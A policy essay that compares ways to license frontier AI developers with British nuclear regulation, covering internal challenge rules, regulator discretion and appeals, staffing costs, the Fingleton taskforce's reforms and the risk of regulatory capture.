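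Conner argues that the result is a de facto licensing system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company knew what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the other end of the political spectrum, had also concluded by late June that the programme amounted to involuntary preapproval.

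All four complaints apply to this episode. Developers could not know the threshold because nobody had published one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the action against Anthropic as an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. This difference may have been justified, since hundreds of millions of people were already using Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 was not yet out, but outsiders had no criteria for checking whether it was.

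Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge the order. The export control statute that the Commerce Department normally uses exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. In June, Just Security, an online legal journal, predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit scheme that lacked a statutory basis. Export controls kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks without a mandatory permit scheme.

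The complaint about politics is the hardest to judge. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of the company's models. The Center for American Progress saw little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, but accepted that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It said the same power could be put to worse uses, such as giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might never find out.

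Neither restriction was imposed on the stated ground of safety culture, so the episode does not show that culture is an unsuitable criterion. A licence based entirely on classified model tests could have the same faults. Still, Anthropic would have been in a worse position if the stated ground had been its culture. It could rerun the alleged jailbreak and compare the result with other companies' models within hours, but it would have had no comparable way to test a claim that its leadership was complacent.

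### One requirement written three ways

A licence could require internal challenge in at least three ways:

- **A broad principle.** "The licensee shall have a good safety culture."
- **An outcome the licensee must arrange.** "The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements for independent challenge."
- **A numbered rule.** "(1) The licensee shall employ at least three full-time challengers. (2) They shall report to a director who has no responsibility for research or products. (3) Managers shall answer each letter of concern within five working days. (4) The challengers shall send the regulator any letter still unresolved after ten."

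The versions can be compared by how each would treat four companies. The first is the large developer imagined earlier, where the last two objectors lost their projects. It now has a challenge team that meets every part of the numbered rule, but managers answer letters on time with "noted", and the frightened challengers mark them resolved. At the second company, leaders speak warmly about safety and staff are happy, but there is no challenge team and nobody has ever objected to anything.

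At a third, colleagues argue constantly and give poor survey answers, but managers have delayed two launches because of objections. They once took eight days to answer a letter because they were running the tests the challengers had asked for. The fourth, a laboratory of 30 people, hires outside evaluators instead of employing its own challengers. The evaluators have twice persuaded it to stop a training run.

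| Company | Should it pass? | Good safety culture | Adequate arrangements | Numbered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with frightened challengers | No | Fails, if staff talk | Depends on how far the inspector looks | Passes wrongly |
| Friendly, with no objections | No | Passes wrongly | Fails | Fails |
| Quarrelsome but responsive | Yes | Fails wrongly | Passes | Fails wrongly |
| Small, with outside evaluators | Yes | Passes | Depends on whether the inspector accepts outsiders | Fails wrongly |

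These companies are invented to show different kinds of error, so the table can't show how common each kind would be. Under the broad principle, an assessor may mistake pleasant manners for safety. The middle version directs the inspector to what happens to objections, but the result depends on how thorough and open-minded the inspector is. Everyone can predict the mistakes under the numbered rule, which is both its advantage and its weakness. Knowing the rule, the quarrelsome company can avoid failing by sending a short reply on the fifth day, and the large company can pass without changing how it treats objectors. The small laboratory would have to add three people to its staff of 30 to comply.

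*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places specific rules and high-level principles on a spectrum, and different requirements can sit at different points on it. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time.

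This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a system with more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Several of the assumptions fit safety culture well: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's.

The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules is weaker. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise, and an inspector who knows too little to write a good rule about challenge may also know too little to recognize good challenge. They also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. This is probably true of a company with a large legal department, but less likely to be true of a start-up that must persuade investors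 it will get a licence.

The requirement for challenge could therefore have two parts. Reporting lines, access to records and deadlines for answering letters are simple enough to become rules early. The regulator would still have to judge whether managers gave an objection serious thought. A company would need to satisfy both parts, so the large developer could no longer pass by meeting deadlines alone. The regulator could waive a rule for a company that achieved the same result differently, such as the small laboratory, but would have to publish the waiver so that others could ask for the same treatment.

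### Limiting the regulator's discretion

The regulator could start by publishing its criteria, which would give developers better notice and give courts and rivals a standard for judging its decisions. Some tests of dangerous abilities may need to stay secret, but Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Criteria for how a company is run seldom need to be secret. The regulator could publish what it looks for and withhold only which of the company's decisions it plans to examine.

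Written reasons would help only if they contained specific facts. A company cannot dispute a finding as vague as "The board has not shown enough commitment to safety", but it can check the minutes if the finding is "The board approved the release on 3 March, before anyone had answered the challengers' letter of 27 February". The regulator could leave out names to protect witnesses, but it should not refuse a licence on an accusation that the company has had no chance to answer. Publishing summaries of its reasons would also build the record of past decisions that a new regulator lacks.

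Giving a company time to correct faults works better for organizational capability than for culture. A company can fill a security post or change a reporting line in 90 days, but persuading frightened employees that speaking up is safe takes longer. The maintenance failings at Sellafield recurred over three years. For cultural faults, the regulator could set a deadline for specific steps, such as an independent investigation of what happened to the last two people who raised objections. In an emergency, it should be able to stop dangerous work first and hear the company's case afterwards.

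An independent appeal would most help a company that believes the regulator is wrong. A tribunal that included people who have run laboratories could re-examine the evidence and replace the decision, which a judge in judicial review normally can't do. It would need to rule quickly, perhaps within 30 days. An applicant would have to wait for the result, but an existing licensee could usually continue its current services under supervision.

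The appeal body would also have to judge the company's safety culture, which is difficult, and it might do no better than the regulator. But it would have less to gain from pleasing or punishing the company, which would give some protection against political pressure. ARI wants penalties that do not depend on "political whims", and that would require appeal judges whom the president could not easily dismiss. Even then, a company that expects to need the regulator's goodwill next year may decide not to appeal.

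Culture assessments would wrongly flag many companies, so a regulator could also restrict their use to deciding how closely to inspect each company. It would refuse or withdraw a licence only if the company had broken a specific duty or lacked a specific capability.

Close scrutiny can still amount to a refusal if officials can always demand one more review before a release, because they can then hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason that anyone could appeal against. A law could prevent this by requiring the regulator to grant or refuse consent at each hold point by a deadline, and by letting the company appeal if the regulator missed it. The drawback is that a badly run company could keep its licence as long as it obeyed the specific rules. The large developer with the frightened challengers would have inspectors at its release meetings, but it could keep training new models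 until the inspectors proved a breach.

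## Who would decide, and at what cost

A licensing body would need people who understand both AI research and how organizations go wrong to prove such a breach. It would have to recruit and pay them, and keep them independent of the companies they inspect and of ministers who want those companies to succeed. Britain is now overhauling its nuclear regulation because a government taskforce found it slow, fragmented and needlessly expensive. An AI regulator that adopted the British licence might develop the same faults.

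### The staff and money it would need

Specialists in human and organizational factors study how workload, incentives and lines of authority affect what people do at work. One might notice that a developer's testers miss faults because they receive each model only a day before launch, and a colleague trained in machine learning could judge how serious those faults were. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* notes that the British nuclear sector is short of human factors specialists (Fingleton, 2025). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has led work on an online course to train more.

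Inspectors also need time with each company. An inspector who has visited a laboratory for three years can notice when its head of security, once outspoken, stops speaking in meetings. And inspectors need a legal right to enter offices, copy records and interview employees alone, because if they visit only by invitation, the company can withdraw it and so control what they find.

ONR gives an idea of the scale. In 2025/26 it had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff and spent £105.7 million, or about £160,000 per full-time equivalent. Its accounts show that £98.5 million of its income, about 93%, came from the nuclear industry. Median pay was £87,184, and 6.1% of staff left during the year. Britain has 36 licensed or authorized nuclear sites, so ONR has about 18 staff and spends about £2.9 million per site. But its staff also assess reactor designs and account for nuclear material,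 and only some ever judge a company's leadership.

As a rough guess, an AI regulator might have 400 staff, with 30 for each of ten developers and 100 for legal work, research and administration. At ONR's spending per employee, it would cost about £64 million a year. If it had to double its staff costs to recruit from AI companies, it would cost about £111 million, or roughly $15 million per developer. That is less than half a percent of what a developer at the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold spends on AI in an average year, but more than 4% for one that only just counts as "large". Delay could cost developers more than the fees. If a new model would earn $1 billion a year, holding it back for a month would postpone about $83 million of revenue.

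Britain and the United States already have government institutes that test AI models. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Both rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can grant or refuse a licence. The British institute's budget is more than half of ONR's, so in Britain money may be less of an obstacle than the lack of legal powers and of people trained to assess management.

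ONR bills companies for the time its inspectors spend on them, and Fingleton criticized how this works. ONR charges the same rate for every inspector, however junior, and its bills are hard to predict, which is a particular problem for smaller companies. It also can't build up reserves. An AI regulator that charged this way and had only ten licensees might lose a tenth of its income whenever it withdrew a licence. A fixed levy, based on each company's past spending on AI development and payable for several years after a licence ended, would reduce that loss.

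### What the nuclear taskforce found

John Fingleton, who once ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce. The government had asked it to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. The taskforce called the industry's safety record excellent but concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

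It blamed ministers and companies as well as regulators. A single defence project could face up to six regulators, with none in charge. Government departments were slow to make decisions. Many contractors were reimbursed for their costs and paid a profit on top, so they had little reason to argue with an expensive demand.

Much of the excess came from safety expectations that kept rising. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice has meant taking any precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes guidance to help its inspectors judge this, but companies often treat the guidance as a list of requirements because complying looks cheaper than arguing. Each company's precautions then become normal practice, and inspectors expect them of the next company.

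Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) need not press a site to reduce radiation further once its normal operation exposes nearby residents to no more than 0.02 millisieverts a year. But Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors treat this level as a goal to reach. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine.

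Some companies take on extra costs before the regulator demands anything. One told the taskforce that it had rejected factory-built modules, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like them. The regulator said nobody had asked it about them. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building, won, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

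### Whether judging organizations caused the costs

The taskforce's most striking examples have little to do with how companies are led.

| Case | Cost or delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fish protection at Hinkley Point C | £700 million | Environmental requirements in the planning consent |
| An extra backup control system at Hinkley Point C | Hundreds of millions of pounds and over a decade of design work | British design expectations that went beyond French ones |
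| Asbestos removal at Winfrith, a closed reactor site | 12 months and about £8.5 million | A change of regulator, followed by a demand for a second asbestos licence |
| Environmental assessments for Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C | 31,401 and 44,260 pages | Environmental law and fear of legal challenges |

The fish protection alone will cost more than six times what ONR spends in a year. EDF's modelling suggests that the protection will save up to about 550 fish a year, nearly all of them twaite shad, but only one salmon about every 12 years.

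The list is only weak evidence that assessing organizations is cheap, because the taskforce did not set out to measure the cost. It also did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, which makes the figures hard to check.

The taskforce did find waste in how organizations check their own work. In the defence sector, second and third teams often repeated technical analysis that the first had already done. The taskforce wanted the first team to do most of that analysis, the second to check the process and the riskiest areas, and the third to check whether the overall arrangements worked. An AI licence that required a safety committee, a challenge team and the regulator's consent could easily lead to the same duplication, so it should give the committee, the team and the regulator different jobs.

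The taskforce also thought that focusing on safety alone had led companies to accept excessive caution and paperwork, and it wanted their boards to value speed and low cost as well. But it warned that people are slower to report hazards in a culture that penalizes dissent, and it recommended that the whole industry adopt ONR's safety culture survey. It evidently did not consider assessing culture one of the burdens to remove.

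The ratchet is the greater danger for AI licensing. If the regulator praised one developer's eight-person challenge team, other developers would probably hire eight challengers, and a laboratory of 30 people would soon find it hard to justify having fewer. Fingleton complained that nuclear regulators are often happy to tell a company its work is not good enough but unwilling to describe what would be. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by publishing examples of small, cheap arrangements it had accepted.

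### The reforms and ONR's independence

The taskforce's main structural proposal is a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members. It would make the final decisions on major nuclear projects across safety, environmental protection and planning, while ONR would keep day-to-day enforcement at existing sites. The chief nuclear inspector would chair the commission, and the prime minister would appoint its independent members. Its secondary duties would include promoting speed and cost-effectiveness.

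Until Parliament creates the commission, a lead regulator, normally ONR, would coordinate the others on each significant project. The taskforce also wanted ministers to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR would then have to treat risks at or below a "broadly acceptable" level as low enough unless it had strong reasons not to. A new law would replace the test of gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. Within ONR, someone not on an important project's team would challenge decisions that looked too cautious.

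The Treasury expected the government to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* notes that the government has since given the sector the strategic instructions that the taskforce wanted. ONR held the first lead-regulator meeting in March 2026. By September it had set up a forum for chief executives and a group to coordinate the regulators, and it supported the planned commission, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The Environment Agency warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work.

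ONR had also used AI to help shorten its guides for inspectors by an average of 36%. Its consultation on the revised Safety Assessment Principles, which include the numerical targets, closed on 18 September. In August, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) concluded that ONR's changes so far were not a radical reset of licensing. It was still unclear how much of ONR's licensing work the commission would take over.

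One argument that these reforms weaken ONR's independence concerns who oversees it. Some people told the taskforce that ONR might become less independent if it answered to a department that promotes nuclear technology, and the taskforce made no recommendation. In July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship of ONR would move on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is responsible for civil nuclear policy. ONR describes the change as administrative. But the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Britain has signed, calls for effective separation between regulators and bodies that promote nuclear energy. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because it both regulated and promoted nuclear energy.

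If a minister wanted a new reactor approved, the government could loosen the definition of tolerable risk or appoint commissioners who were impatient to build, without ordering ONR to approve it. 39 Essex Chambers expects that some risks that would now stop a licence application may become acceptable, and warns against losing appropriate caution entirely.

Fingleton replies that the government should decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of nuclear power, since this is a judgement about society's values. The taskforce also insisted that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. This division could work for radiation doses, because ministers can set a number in advance and leave inspectors to apply it. It would be harder to maintain for safety culture, because nobody can specify how much fear of managers is tolerable. A duty to promote speed could therefore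 influence every doubtful case.

### How an AI regulator could be captured

A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees, often without anyone breaking the law. An AI regulator would be at high risk of capture because it would oversee so few companies. If there were ten developers, an inspector who angered one might lose a tenth of their best future employers. The regulator would also depend on these companies for much of its knowledge of how frontier models work.

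Leading developers can also offer experienced researchers several times ONR's median salary, often with shares. Fingleton found that several British regulators, including the Environment Agency, paid too little to attract and keep the people they needed. ONR's low turnover suggests that a regulator can keep its specialists, but nuclear engineers probably have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI researchers.

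Secondments can help inspectors understand the industry, and the taskforce wanted more secondments. Some people in the nuclear industry regard the existing exchange scheme as a way to recruit staff. An AI inspector who spent a year at a developer might understand its tests better afterwards, but might also have friends there and hope to be offered a job.

The state may be a customer too. A defence ministry that relies on a developer's models would have reason to oppose stopping that developer's work. At Sellafield, which the state owns, ONR has met every quarter since 2014 with the company, its owner, the energy department and two other public bodies to remove obstacles to the clean-up. Fingleton credits this group with real progress in reducing the site's worst hazards. But regular meetings with people who share a goal could also make a regulator reluctant to stop the work.

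British nuclear regulation seems to have the opposite problem, since the taskforce found inspectors too cautious and companies too ready to agree with them. This may be because nuclear companies can often pass the cost of caution on to taxpayers or customers. An AI developer with rivals a few months behind would bear much of the cost of delay itself, so it would argue harder with its regulator, which would be more likely to become too lenient.

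A regulator's own culture also needs checking. An independent study of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found that its staff aimed to be open-minded and accountable, but in practice also emphasized protecting ONR's reputation and avoiding risk. An AI regulator could publish a similar study of itself every few years.

Moving inspectors between companies would keep them from getting too close to the people they inspect, but they need long contact with a company to judge it well. As a compromise, the regulator could assign each developer at least three inspectors on three-year terms and replace one each year, so that at least two always know the company. It could also ban inspectors from owning AI shares and make them wait a year before joining a company they had inspected. Both rules would make the job less attractive, so the regulator would have to pay inspectors more.

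### A public body, a private assessor or both

A government licensing body could have strong legal powers and would answer to the public. But it might hire slowly, pay too little and face pressure from ministers.

Private assessors could recruit faster and pay market salaries. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be private assessors, and they could lose their licences over an unsafe model, which would give them a reason to assess models carefully. They would have less reason to assess culture carefully, because a badly run company may go years without a visible failure. A developer that can choose its verifier may also avoid one known for asking difficult questions.

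In a mixed model, private assessors would gather much of the evidence, while the government would assign them to companies, pay them from the levy and decide whether to grant the licence. Developers could not then reward a lenient assessor with more work. Relying too heavily on outside assessors has caused problems in the nuclear sector. Fingleton found that some regulators and companies had contracted out so much assessment that they sustained a consultancy business that benefited from complexity, and that this weakened the regulators' own scrutiny. In the defence sector, heavy reliance on contractors also led to duplicated technical work.

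A mixed model still looks like the best way to start, because a new public body could not hire enough specialists at once. The regulator would need enough expertise to notice poor work, making it the kind of "intelligent customer" that ONR expects nuclear companies to be. Each year, it could repeat two of the ten company assessments with its own staff and compare the results. It should also conduct the confidential interviews itself, since employees may hesitate to criticize their managers to a private firm that those managers might later hire.

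Britain could create such a body by giving its AI Security Institute the power to license developers, but companies may share unreleased models with the institute partly because it cannot punish them. Putting the licensing staff in a separate organization would preserve more of that cooperation. Both organizations would then need AI specialists, and would compete with each other and with the developers to hire them.
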